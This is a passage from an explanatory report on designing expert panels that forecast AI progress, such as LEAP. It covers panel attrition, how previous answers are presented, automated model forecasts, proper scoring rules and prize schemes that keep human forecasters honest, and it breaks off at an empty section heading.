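Of the 272 experts in the MIT study, 214 (79%) completed all three passes. If those who disagreed with the majority were more likely to drop out, the remaining answers would be closer together even if nobody had changed their mind. Organisers should measure convergence only among those who answered every time.

The longer a panel runs, the more time it has to lose people, which survey researchers call *attrition*. Wagner, Leissou and colleagues (2026) review survey design features related to attrition in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*. Missed rounds also cause problems. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, people often miss rounds, leave or join, and according to *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), the combined forecast can then swing for no good reason.

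Suppose half of a 100-member panel puts the chance of a milestone at 20% and the other half puts it at 60%. If 20 members of the 20% group skip the next wave, the average rises from 40% to 45% and the median from 40% to 60%, even though nobody changed their forecast.

Recruiting replacements fills the gaps but may change the panel in other ways. Clements (2020), in *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?*, points out that newcomers may differ from regulars if people learn to forecast with practice, and that those about to leave may differ from those who stay. Organisers should probably report a new panelist's first few waves separately until they know whether newcomers differ.

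Payment helps to keep people on a panel, but it isn't the only factor. LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters half that and members of the public $8. Yet superforecasters spend about twice as long on each survey as experts do, and they seem less likely to miss one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes 58 of the 60 superforecasters who took part in the first three waves, but only 277 of the 339 experts. Superforecasters may enjoy forecasting more, or have fewer demands on their time.

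Organisers can also make pay depend on regular attendance. According to *About the Forecasting Panel*, members of a panel that forecasts the results of social science studies receive $200 for the panel's first six months if they complete 80% of the surveys. This discourages skipping surveys, but if there are 20, someone who has already missed five can no longer earn the money and has no financial reason to do the rest. LEAP's payment per survey avoids that problem, and adding a small attendance bonus to it might work better than either scheme alone.

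Panelists who stay may still put in little effort. Murphy and colleagues exclude a panelist whose surveys take less than 15 minutes on average and whose rationales average fewer than ten words. They require both because some panelists finish quickly after legitimately skipping questions they have inside information about. Over the first three waves, the rule removed two experts and 35 members of the public.

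Such a rule catches only the most obvious cases. Someone who takes 16 minutes will pass whatever they write, as will someone who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot after two minutes. The institute also raises any forecast for FrontierMath that falls below the best score so far, since the record can't go down. The correction is sensible, but organisers should keep a note of the original answer, because it suggests that the panelist misread the question or didn't look at the background data.

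Written rationales make these problems easier to spot and give panelists something to discuss in a revision round. Experts' rationales in LEAP average 92 words, or about 500 words per survey of five or six questions. Writing them takes up a good part of the 44 minutes that the median expert spends. If time is short, organizers could ask for full rationales on two or three questions and a sentence on each of the others. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, one reader suggested an optional box at the end for further thoughts, which would add little work.

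### Showing panelists their earlier answers

When a question is repeated in a later round, organisers have to decide whether to show panelists their previous answers. The MIT study filled these in automatically. This saves time when the rounds are a month apart and each expert has dozens of ratings to review. But organisers then can't tell whether a panelist who leaves an answer unchanged has reconsidered it or clicked through without thinking.

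Leaving the box blank makes changes between rounds harder to interpret. Forecasting Research Institute staff repeated a LEAP question after nine months, by which time few people would remember their exact answer. Someone who wrote 30% last time and writes 35% now may have learned something, or may just have picked a different round number.

Organisers can get the benefits of both a fresh answer and a reminder of the old one by asking in two steps. The panelist first answers afresh. She then sees her old forecast and rationale next to the new one, and either keeps the new answer or changes it, adding a sentence on what has changed since last time. The organisers should save the answers from both steps. If they are unsure how much the reminder matters, they can show the old answer first to a random half of the panel and compare the size of the two halves' revisions.

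The panel's earlier results may also anchor its forecasts. LEAP publishes a report on each wave, so anyone answering a repeated question may already know the earlier median answer. Repeating questions therefore turns even a plain survey into something like a slow Delphi study. Organisers could ask panelists whether they remember the published figure.

### Forecasts between waves

Experts' views may change a great deal between waves, especially after a major new model appears. The organisers could send the panel a single extra question at such times. At LEAP's usual rate, this would cost about $30 per expert, or around $10,000 for all 339. The organisers should decide in advance what kind of news calls for an extra question. Otherwise they may ask after surprising advances and never after quiet months, which would make the record look more dramatic than it should.

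AI models can forecast far more often than human panels. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system, launched in September, in which four leading models forecast catastrophic risks every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short rationale. The published figure is the median of the four. The models can also answer the many conditional questions that would exhaust a human panel, such as how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected.

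On 10 September 2026, the models' median forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. LEAP's experts, answering a similar question in May and June, had given 0.3% and 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. But skill on questions that resolve soon may not carry over to rare events decades away, so we can't infer from this result whether 6% or 2% is more accurate for 2050.

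The weekly series can also shift when its models are replaced. It uses the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with one from each model family, so the lineup changes as companies release new models. At launch, two of the four came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If a new model with the same forecast as Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would drop from 6% to below 4%, even though no model had changed its forecast. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would reveal such a shift.

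Even a very accurate model could not replace the panel's record. Policymakers who want to know whether experts have become more worried since the spring need the experts' own forecasts, as does anyone who later wants to check which experts were right. Agreement between the models and the panel would also be weak confirmation, because the models can find the experts' published forecasts on the web. The Forecasting Research Institute calls automated forecasting a "supplement to human elicitation". Organisers could use it to decide when to send the panel an extra question, provided panelists don't see the models' answers before giving their own.

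## Scoring forecasts whose outcomes are known

Once a question has resolved, organisers can score each forecast against its outcome using a formula called a *scoring rule*. The choice of rule can affect the forecasts themselves, because if panelists care about their scores, a badly chosen rule can reward them for reporting something they don't believe.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her true belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score.

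### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A panelist who gives an event a probability of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose she believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. Her score will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so she expects

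p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), depends only on her belief, so her report can't change it. The second term is zero if she reports her belief and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80%, her expected score is 0.16. Reporting 70% raises it to 0.17, which is only 0.01 worse, while reporting 50% is 0.09 worse. Because the penalty is squared, small departures from honesty raise her expected score very little, and luck can easily hide the difference. Over 30 independent questions on which she correctly believes the probability is 80%, reporting 70% every time would give her a better total than reporting 80% about 24% of the time.

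Scoring forecasts by their absolute difference from the outcome, instead of the square of that difference, can encourage panelists to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. A panelist who believed 80% would expect a penalty of 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q for reporting a probability q. This penalty falls as q rises, so her best report would be 100%. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to elicit beliefs, note that such a linear rule generally rewards reports of 0% or 100%.

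### Confident misses

The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two scores differ most when someone is confident and wrong:

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
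| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

If a predicted event doesn't happen, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 99.9% only slightly more than one of 99%. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches 100%. A single wrong forecast of 100%, even a typing error, therefore gives the panelist an infinite penalty that her other forecasts can't offset.

A panel with few outcomes has good reason to prefer the Brier score to the logarithmic score, because the Brier score limits the penalty for a single miss. A panelist who honestly reports 80% on each of a year's 30 questions can expect a total logarithmic penalty of about 15. One miss at 99.9% would add about 6.9, nearly half of that total. Under the Brier score, the expected total is 4.8, and a single miss can add at most 1.

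The Brier score is poorly suited to judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose a panelist believes that a catastrophe has a 1% chance and reports 0.1%. Her expected Brier score worsens by about 0.00008, less than a hundredth of how much it would worsen if she reported 70% when she believed 80%. Her expected logarithmic score worsens by 0.014, more than half as much as it would for that ten-point error. For questions about catastrophes, organisers could use the logarithmic score and limit reports to a range such as 0.01% to 99.99%, which keeps the largest penalty to about 9.2. Even then, a forecaster's score on a few such questions would depend mostly on whether a catastrophe had happened.

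### Quantiles and point estimates

The usual proper score for quantile forecasts is the *pinball loss*. Suppose a panelist gives 40 as her 25th percentile. If the outcome is 60, which is 20 above her forecast, her loss is 0.25 × 20 = 5. If the outcome is 20, which is 20 below, her loss is 0.75 × 20 = 15. The loss for any percentile is that percentage of the gap when the outcome is above the forecast, and the remaining percentage when it is below.

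To see why this rewards honesty, suppose she raises her 25th percentile by one unit. She saves 0.25 if the outcome is above it and loses 0.75 if the outcome is below. These balance when the outcome is three times as likely to be above as below, which is true at her real 25th percentile. The same reasoning works for any other percentile.

Organisers can add up the losses on several percentiles, such as the 25th, 50th and 75th. If a panelist gave 9%, 18% and 28% for AI-assisted work hours in 2030, as LEAP's median expert did, and the outcome were 12%, she would lose 0.75, 3 and 4, a total of 7.75. A much more certain colleague who gave 17%, 18% and 19% would lose 8.5. But if the outcome were 18%, the narrow forecast would lose only 0.5 and the wide one 4.75. A single outcome near the middle always gives the overconfident panelist the better score, and her total loss becomes the larger one only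 when enough outcomes have fallen far from the middle.

When organisers ask for a single number instead, they need to decide which number they want. Scoring by squared error rewards panelists for reporting their mean. Suppose a panelist thinks that private investment in AI in 2030 has a 60% chance of being $200 billion and a 40% chance of being $700 billion. Her median is $200 billion, but her mean is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 700 = $400 billion. Her expected squared error, in squared billions of dollars, is 100,000 if she reports her median and 60,000 if she reports her mean. The difference of 40,000 is the square of the 200 between the two reports, just as (q − p)² was the penalty for misreporting a probability.

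If organisers scored the same answers by absolute error, her median would have the lower expected penalty (200, against 240 for the mean). Forecasts of AI progress are often lopsided, because a panelist who expects modest growth may also see some chance of explosive growth, which can put her mean far from her median. The question should therefore ask for whichever of the two the scoring rule rewards, rather than for a "best guess".

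### Milestones that have not arrived

Organisers can score a panelist's forecast of when AI will reach a milestone before the milestone arrives. They can ask for the probability that it will arrive by the end of each of several years, and treat each year as a separate yes-or-no question.

For example, suppose Ana expects the milestone soon and Ben expects it later:

| Milestone reached by the end of | Ana | Ben |
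|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 5% |
| 2028 | 50% | 10% |
| 2029 | 65% | 20% |
| 2030 | 75% | 30% |

If AI has not reached the milestone by the end of 2028, two questions have resolved as "no". Ana's Brier scores add up to 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, and Ben's to about 0.01. If AI then reaches the milestone in 2029, the questions for 2029 and 2030 both resolve as "yes". Ana's total rises by 0.185 to 0.525, and Ben's rises by 1.13 to 1.14.

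The total score is proper because each of its parts is proper. Panelists who think AI may never reach the milestone can answer easily, since their probabilities don't have to rise to 100%. But until the milestone arrives, every resolved question has the answer "no", so the early standings always favour panelists who expected slow progress. Organisers therefore can't rely on those standings to pick out the best forecasters.

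These questions overlap, as do other forecasts of one quantity at several dates. Extending the table to 2035 would penalise Ben several more times for what is largely one mistake. Organisers can avoid this by scoring each year's chance of arrival *given that the milestone has not arrived already*. Ana gave a 70% chance to no arrival in 2027 and, given that, a 50/70 (71%) chance to no arrival in 2028. By the end of 2028, her logarithmic scores for the two years add up to 0.69, the same as the score for the 50% chance she gave to no arrival in either year. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the scoring stops, with totals of 1.90 for Ana and 2.30 for Ben.

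The organisers must choose the years themselves. If they asked each panelist for the year by which she saw a 25% chance of arrival, and scored that as a 25% forecast when the year came, she could improve her score by naming a year so soon that the milestone was sure not to have arrived. Her Brier score would then be 0.0625, while an honest answer would have an expected score of 0.1875.

If panelists have already given quantile dates for a milestone, organisers can still score them with the pinball loss at a checkpoint chosen in advance, such as the end of 2028. They replace any forecast or arrival date after the checkpoint with the checkpoint itself. If the milestone has not arrived by then, a panelist whose 50% date was the end of 2027 has a loss of 0.5, because her date was at least a year too early. A panelist whose 50% date was 2045 has no loss so far.

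### How LEAP scores and pays

LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities, pinball loss for quantiles and squared error for point estimates. It pays experts a flat $166.67 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) reports that paying forecasters directly by a proper score is rare outside laboratories. Most contests pay only the top-ranked forecasters, which can reward extreme forecasts.

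To compare panelists across questions, Murphy and colleagues must put the scores on a common scale. Otherwise, a $50 billion error in forecasting AI investment would far outweigh a 5-percentage-point error in forecasting a benchmark score. They plan to *normalise* scores by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation (a measure of spread), often after limiting the influence of extreme values. In their 2025 paper, they leave the full method to later updates.

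Normalising scores can make a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose half the panel gives an event a 5% chance and the other half gives it 15%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.0225, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If it does happen, their scores are 0.9025 and 0.7225, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a given difference in Brier score count nine times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. A panelist who believed the chance was 10% would then get her best expected score by reporting about 1%.

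Dividing scores by a number that depends on the outcome can make them improper. Subtracting the panel's average score doesn't cause this problem in a large panel, because one person's forecast barely affects the average. Organisers can instead divide by a number they know beforehand, such as the spread of the panel's forecasts or the size of past changes in the quantity. The 2025 paper doesn't specify which standard deviation LEAP will use, so it's unclear whether LEAP's normalised scores will be proper.

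The Forecasting Research Institute has since changed how it presents scores in another project, ForecastBench, where it introduced the *Brier Index* in March 2026. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, the company that supplied LEAP's superforecasters, describes how the index converts Brier scores to a scale on which 100% is perfect foresight and 50% is the score for always answering 50%. Epoch AI adds that 0% is maximally wrong and that the scores are adjusted for difficulty.

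Leaving aside the difficulty adjustment, one conversion that fits those three points is 100% minus the square root of the average Brier score. This index is easier to read and leaves rankings unchanged. But LEAP should not calculate prizes by taking the square root for each question separately, because the square root of a single Brier score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and using it would bring back the improper linear rule.

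LEAP handles late joiners by making each panelist's exposure to prizes proportional to the share of questions she answers. Murphy and colleagues promise that answering a question will never reduce a panelist's chance of winning. Separate prizes for each question would keep that promise, but a single prize for the best average score would not, because someone with an excellent average could protect it by skipping a hard question.

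In each wave, panelists can also win prizes for their written rationales, which human judges and large language models score. LEAP keeps the scoring criteria secret so that panelists can't write to please the judges. The prizes don't depend on outcomes, so panelists may win one years before they learn whether their reasoning was right.

### When honesty stops paying

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the panelist cares solely about her expected score. Suppose organisers pay $100 × (1 − Brier score) for each question. A panelist who believes 80% and reports it gets $96 if the event happens and $36 if it doesn't, an average of $84. If she reports 70%, she gets $91 or $51, an average of $83. Reporting 70% lowers her expected payment by $1 but narrows the gap between her two possible payments from $60 to $40.

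A risk-averse person may accept that trade. For example, someone who valued money by its square root, and considered only this payment, would do best by reporting about 74%. Reporting a probability closer to 50% than one's actual belief is called *shading*, and it makes a panel look less certain than it is.

Small payments make risk less important, although Charness and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid risk even then. Small payments also weaken the reason to answer carefully. Charness and colleagues quote the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who warned in 1926 of people's "reluctance to bother about trifles". At LEAP's flat rate, the median expert earns about $3.80 a minute. Correcting a ten-point error under the $100 scheme would be worth $1, or 16 seconds of her time. To make that correction worth a minute, the organisers would have to offer about $380 a question. Over 30 outcomes, that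 could come to $11,400 per expert, several times the $2,000 of flat pay for a year.

A panelist's personal interest in the outcome is harder to deal with. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, works out how it distorts reports when the reward is a chance of a fixed prize. Simply wanting an event to happen makes no difference, because a forecast can't make it happen. What matters is whether the prize would be worth more to the panelist in one outcome than in the other. Her best report then satisfies

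reported odds = believed odds × (value of the prize if the event happens ÷ its value if it doesn't),

where odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

An employee of an AI company may own shares that will soar if AI reaches a milestone. He would then be rich, and an extra $1,000 would mean less to him, perhaps half as much. If he believes the milestone has an 80% chance, his odds are 4 to 1, but his best report has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If he believes 50%, his best report is 33%. Reporting a lower probability insures him against the milestone not arriving. Someone who would enjoy winning more if the milestone arrived, perhaps because she had predicted it publicly, would report a probability that is too high.

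Experiments give mixed evidence on how much a stake in the outcome biases people's forecasts. In one that Charness and colleagues describe, the more a participant had bet on an event, the more biased their stated probability for it was. In another, people who traded an asset forecast its value about as accurately as observers who were paid only for accuracy.

Panelists may also want to influence the published number. Staff at an AI company might want policymakers to expect slow progress, because they fear regulation, or investors to expect fast progress. Under the $100 scheme, misstating a forecast by ten points costs a panelist only $1 on average. One person has little influence on a large panel, but colleagues may share the same interest, and weighting can amplify their influence. LEAP's weights raise the share of top-lab employees from 8% towards 18%, so if all of them moved their forecasts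 ten points in the same direction, the weighted average would shift by up to 1.8 points instead of 0.8.

An expert may think that the chance of a milestone is somewhere between 50% and 70%, and ordinary scoring rules can't reward her for reporting that range. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, find no way to make a scoring rule strictly proper for such ranges without involving the decision-maker who will use the forecast. In their scheme, the decision-maker tells forecasters which methods she might use to turn a range into a decision, such as taking the average or preparing for the worst, and how likely she is to use each. The scoring rule then draws one of these methods at random. For a panel that already asks a lot of busy people, telling them to report the middle of their range is probably good enough.

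### Remedies and what they assume

Organisers can measure how much each panelist shades her reports away from her beliefs, and correct for it. They ask her to report probabilities for events with known chances, such as drawing a red ball from a bag with 80 red balls out of 100, under the same payment scheme. If she reports 74% for the ball, they read her 74% on an AI question as 80%. This assumes she shades her reports on AI milestones the same way she does for balls in a bag. The extra questions also take up survey time, and the correction will contain errors.

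The *binarized scoring rule* avoids the need to measure attitudes to risk by paying in chances of a fixed prize. With a prize of $100 and the Brier score, it works as follows:

1. The panelist reports a probability.
2. When the question resolves, the organisers calculate 1 minus her Brier score. If she reported 80% and the event happened, this is 0.96.
3. They draw a random number between 0 and 1.
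4. She wins the $100 if the number is no higher than 0.96, and nothing otherwise.

If she believes 80%, an honest report gives her an 84% chance of winning overall, and a report of 70% gives her 83%. Since she can only win $100 or nothing, shading her report lowers her chance of winning and no longer makes her payment safer. The rule therefore works for both cautious people and gamblers, as long as they prefer a higher chance of the prize.

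A scoring rule that rewards panelists with chances in a prize draw still assumes that they can combine the chance of the event with the chance of winning the draw, and that they treat the two kinds of chance alike. The prize must also be worth the same to them whatever happens, so the rule doesn't solve the problem of an employee whose shares change in value with the outcome. In practice, panelists who are told precisely how the incentives work can make errors much like those made under the ordinary Brier score.

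The binarized rule may also award the prize to someone who forecast badly over someone who forecast well. When a panel has few outcomes, panelists therefore learn little from their payments about how well they forecast. Organisers who use the rule should send panelists their actual scores separately from the prize money.

*Probability matching* also pays a fixed prize, but replaces the formula with a series of choices. In each row of a list, the panelist chooses between winning the prize if AI reaches the milestone and winning it with a stated chance, such as 10%, 20% or 30%. The organisers pick one row at random and pay according to her choice. If she bets on the milestone until the stated chance reaches 60%, then switches to the stated chance, they infer that she thinks the milestone has about a 60% chance of being reached.

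This method is easier to understand than a scoring formula, but it will understate the beliefs of people who dislike unknown chances. Such a panelist may believe the milestone has a 60% chance and still prefer a known 50% chance of the prize to winning it if the milestone arrives. This preference could well be common for AI milestones, where nobody knows the true odds. Organisers could check for it by running the same list of choices for the milestone *not* arriving. If the two inferred probabilities add up to well under 100%, they reflect her dislike of unknown chances as well as her beliefs.

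To detect a personal stake, Tsakas adds one question after the binarized rule. The organisers need some action of their own that would make the event slightly more likely. Suppose they could give computing time to a team trying to reach the milestone. The panelist chooses between two coin tosses:

- Heads, she wins the prize and the team gets the computing time. Tails, neither happens.
- Heads, she wins the prize. Tails, the team gets the computing time.

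If she prefers to receive the prize and the computing time together, the prize is worth more to her when the milestone is reached, and her earlier report was too high. If she prefers to receive one or the other, her report was too low. The employee with shares should choose the second toss. The organisers pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, so that this question does not affect the earlier report.

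The test shows the direction of the distortion but not its size. It also requires an action that panelists care about only for its effect on the milestone, but many AI experts would have strong feelings about a survey that funded AI development. The test also doesn't detect panelists who want to influence the published number.

For most panels, disclosure is more practical. Organisers can ask panelists about their employer and relevant investments, and publish results with and without those who have a stake. Publishing the median as well as the average also limits the influence of a few extreme answers, though it protects less against many panelists leaning the same way.

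### What experiments have found

Charness and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared ways of eliciting beliefs and found that complex payment schemes, including proper scoring rules, do not systematically outperform asking people without paying for accuracy. Unpaid participants may answer carelessly or use their answers to justify earlier choices, but participants under complex schemes showed biases that appear just as serious.

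The likely reason is that people can't see why honest reporting maximizes their expected payment. Experimenters often present the Brier score as a table of about 100 pairs of payments and ask participants to choose a row. Changing a single payment could make honest reporting a mistake for some beliefs, so nobody can confirm that honesty is best just by looking at the table. If participants report honestly because the experimenter told them they would earn more that way, the result depends on their trust in the experimenter, not on the formula.

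Charness and colleagues suspect that simple payments would work better, such as a fixed prize for a guess within a few points of the truth. Very few studies have compared such payments with either complex rules or unpaid answers. They are not always proper, because the range most likely to contain the outcome may be far from a panelist's mean or median. In the earlier investment example, the panelist would win most often by guessing $200 billion, and the organisers would not learn that the panelist saw a 40% chance of $700 billion.

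But Murphy and colleagues cite research in which forecasters with a proper scoring rule were more accurate than forecasters without incentives. The two findings may be compatible. Participants in a laboratory experiment can often state their belief after a moment's thought, while a forecast about the world improves if the forecaster looks things up. Knowing that someone will check the answer could encourage forecasters to do that research, even if they never study the scoring formula.

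For an AI panel, the main benefit of a proper rule may be that it doesn't reward experts for misreporting their beliefs, since a few dollars are unlikely to make them much more honest. Organisers should still explain the rule, which is easier than in most experiments because many of the panelists can follow the algebra. A calculator in the survey would help the rest by letting them enter what they believe and what they are thinking of reporting, and see the difference in expected score.

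## Awarding prizes when there are few questions

Organisers like to give one large prize to whoever scores best, because it attracts attention and avoids hundreds of small payments. But someone competing for it cares only about beating the others, and reporting the probabilities they actually believe is often a poor way to do that.

### Why a prize for the best score rewards exaggeration

Suppose two panelists compete on one question, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. Both believe the event is 70% likely, and the first reports 70%. If the second also reports 70%, they tie and each has an even chance of the prize. If she reports 71% instead, she has the better score whenever the event happens, so she wins 70% of the time. Her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001.

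She would rarely know her rival's exact report. Suppose she believes the probability is p, reports q, and thinks that her rival's report has no connection with the outcome. If the event happens, she wins when the rival's report is below hers. If it doesn't, she wins when it is above. Leaving ties aside, her chance of winning is

pF(q) + (1 − p)(1 − F(q)) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)F(q),

where F(q) is the chance that the rival reports less than q. When p is above 50%, this never falls as q rises, so no report beats 100%. When p is below 50%, no report beats 0%.

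*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) studies a milder case, in which two forecasters report on one event and each cares partly about a proper score and partly about beating the other. It shows that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Even a slight rivalry can make exaggeration worthwhile. In the 70% example, if the score paid $100 × (1 − Brier score), moving to 71% would cost a cent on average and raise the chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points, so any bonus above five cents would justify the move.

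Exaggeration also makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A reader who knew how much the forecasters exaggerated could correct for it, but an AI panel's organisers would have to estimate this from very few outcomes.

Some contestants do behave this way. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to forecast American college basketball games, run by the data-science platform Kaggle. In an interview that Witkowski et al. quote, he said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

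The distortion is different for forecasts of quantities. Suppose three panelists all think a benchmark score is equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 100, and the closest forecast wins. If all three report 50, each wins a third of the time. If one switches to 49, she wins whenever the score is below 49.5, which is almost half the time. Her best report is therefore not extreme, but it still differs from her true forecast.

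### Why few questions make it worse

A panelist who believes 80% but reports 95% will usually score better on a single question than if she had reported 80%. If she does this on several independent questions, her total will beat her honest total 33% of the time with five questions, 12% with 30 and 3% with 100. Her expected loss from exaggerating grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the random variation in her total grows more slowly.

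In a large panel, though, 30 questions may not be enough to discourage her from exaggerating. The more rivals she has, the better the winning score is likely to be, and the more luck she needs. Suppose she thinks she needs a total Brier score below 2.8 to win. If she honestly reports 80% for each event, she scores below 2.8 only if at most two of the 30 events fail to happen, which has a 4% chance. If she reports 95%, she can have up to three failures, which has a 12% chance. Exaggerating worsens her expected total from 4.8 to about 5.5 but almost triples her chance of the prize.

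Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that even many questions do not guarantee honest reports when one forecaster is far ahead. Suppose she knows that each of 32 events has either a 90% or a 10% chance, while her rivals know nothing and always report 50%. If she reports honestly, she beats them unless ten or more outcomes go against her. Moving her reports halfway towards theirs, to 70% and 30%, lowers her expected score but also reduces her risk of losing, because she still wins if twelve outcomes go against her.

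Her gain is tiny, since in this example she would win more than 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly. But anyone who used her forecasts would be misled by 20 points on every question. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about each other's reports and both have a real chance of winning. This is more likely when there are not too many questions. The finding is somewhat reassuring for a small contest between equals, but it covers two forecasters, not several hundred.

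### How often the best forecaster wins

Even if everyone is honest, the best forecaster may have little chance of winning. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 300 honest contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best contestants never won.

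In head-to-head comparisons, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. But in a large contest, the most accurate contestants all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so as a group they have little more chance of an exceptional score than any one of them has alone. Less accurate contestants make forecasts that differ from one another, so among 200 of them, at least one will probably score exceptionally well because their errors happen to be in the direction of the outcomes.

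If every event has a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster always scores 25 over 100 questions. Someone who reports 40% or 60% at random expects to score 26, but chance moves that score by about one point either way, so he beats the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. Among a hundred such people, several will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster.

The paradox weakens if nobody is very accurate. When Aldous set typical errors to range from 15 to 45 points, better contestants won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. AI milestones may be closer to this case, since even the best forecasters could be far from the true probabilities.

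Aldous also points out that his main model treats contestants' errors as independent, though real forecasters' errors rarely are. In another simulation, half the contestants always estimated too high and half too low. Accurate contestants tended to win when about as many events happened as the true probabilities implied, but biased contestants tended to win when far more or far fewer did. An AI panel split between people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress closely resembles this setup, so in a year with several surprising advances, the prize would probably go to someone who always expects fast progress.

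### A prize lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski et al. conclude that no contest without randomness can make honesty strictly the best strategy for every possible belief. From one panelist's point of view, each report she could make determines the combinations of outcomes in which she wins. There are finitely many sets of such combinations but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must give her the same chance of winning.

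Their alternative, the Event Lotteries Forecaster (ELF), draws the winner at random but gives better forecasters a better chance. It builds on Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), who proposed in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* to pay each forecaster according to how far she beats the others' average. For one question, ELF works as follows:

1. Each panelist reports a probability.
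2. When the question resolves, the organisers give each panelist a quadratic score of 1 minus her Brier score.
3. From each panelist's score, they subtract the average score of all the other panelists.
4. They add 1 and divide by the number of panelists. The result is her chance of the prize.
5. They draw the winner using those chances.

Suppose three panelists report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If the event happens, the first scores 0.99 and the others average 0.795, so her chance is (1 + 0.99 − 0.795) ÷ 3, or about 0.398. The full results are:

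| Report | Score if it happens | Chance of prize | Score if it doesn't | Chance of prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.398 | 0.19 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.323 | 0.64 | 0.390 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.278 | 0.75 | 0.445 |

The chances always add up to 1. A panelist's report affects her own chance only through her own score, and the organisers divide by the number of panelists, which doesn't depend on the outcome. She therefore maximises her chance of the prize by maximising her expected score, which she does by reporting her true belief. If the first panelist believes 90%, reporting 90% gives her an overall chance of 37.5%, while reporting 100% would lower it to 37.2%.

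The score needs an upper and a lower limit, or some of the chances of winning could be negative. This rules out the logarithmic score. Forecasts of quantities also work if the organisers set a range for the outcome in advance.

Organisers can extend ELF to several questions in two ways. They can average each panelist's chances over all the questions and draw once, or they can hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Witkowski et al. call the second version I-ELF, where the I stands for "independent".

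The single draw gives panelists an incentive to report honestly even if the questions are closely related, but it gives good forecasters little advantage. No panelist's chance of winning can exceed two divided by the number of panelists. For 339 people, that limit is 0.59%, compared with 0.29% if the winner were picked at random. I-ELF favours good forecasters more when there are enough questions, because small advantages add up over many lotteries. If the outcomes are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

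### What happens when milestones share causes

I-ELF makes honesty the best strategy only if panelists' beliefs about different questions are independent. Learning the outcome of one question, or what others reported on it, must not change a panelist's view of another question. She can still think that her rivals are better informed than she is.

AI milestones clearly violate this. A panelist who sees a new model pass one benchmark early should raise her forecasts for others, and a chip shortage could delay every milestone.

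An extreme case shows how this affects honesty. Suppose two panelists forecast 31 milestones that either all arrive or all fail to arrive. One believes there is an 80% chance that they arrive, and her rival reports 50% on each. If she reports 80% throughout, she has about a 71% chance of winning most of the lotteries. If she reports 100%, her chance rises to about 74%. Because the 31 lotteries mostly repeat the same comparison, whoever scores better on the single underlying event will usually win, so the contest in effect reverts to one question with a prize for the best score.

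Real milestones are less closely linked than this, so the temptation would be smaller. But shared causes also make it harder to identify the best forecaster. Witkowski et al. prove that if all events are copies of one another, no contest can reliably identify that forecaster, no matter how many events there are.

When a panel using I-ELF runs in waves, the organisers can announce outcomes as they come in, but they should not draw any lottery winners until they have collected every forecast.

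### How many questions it takes

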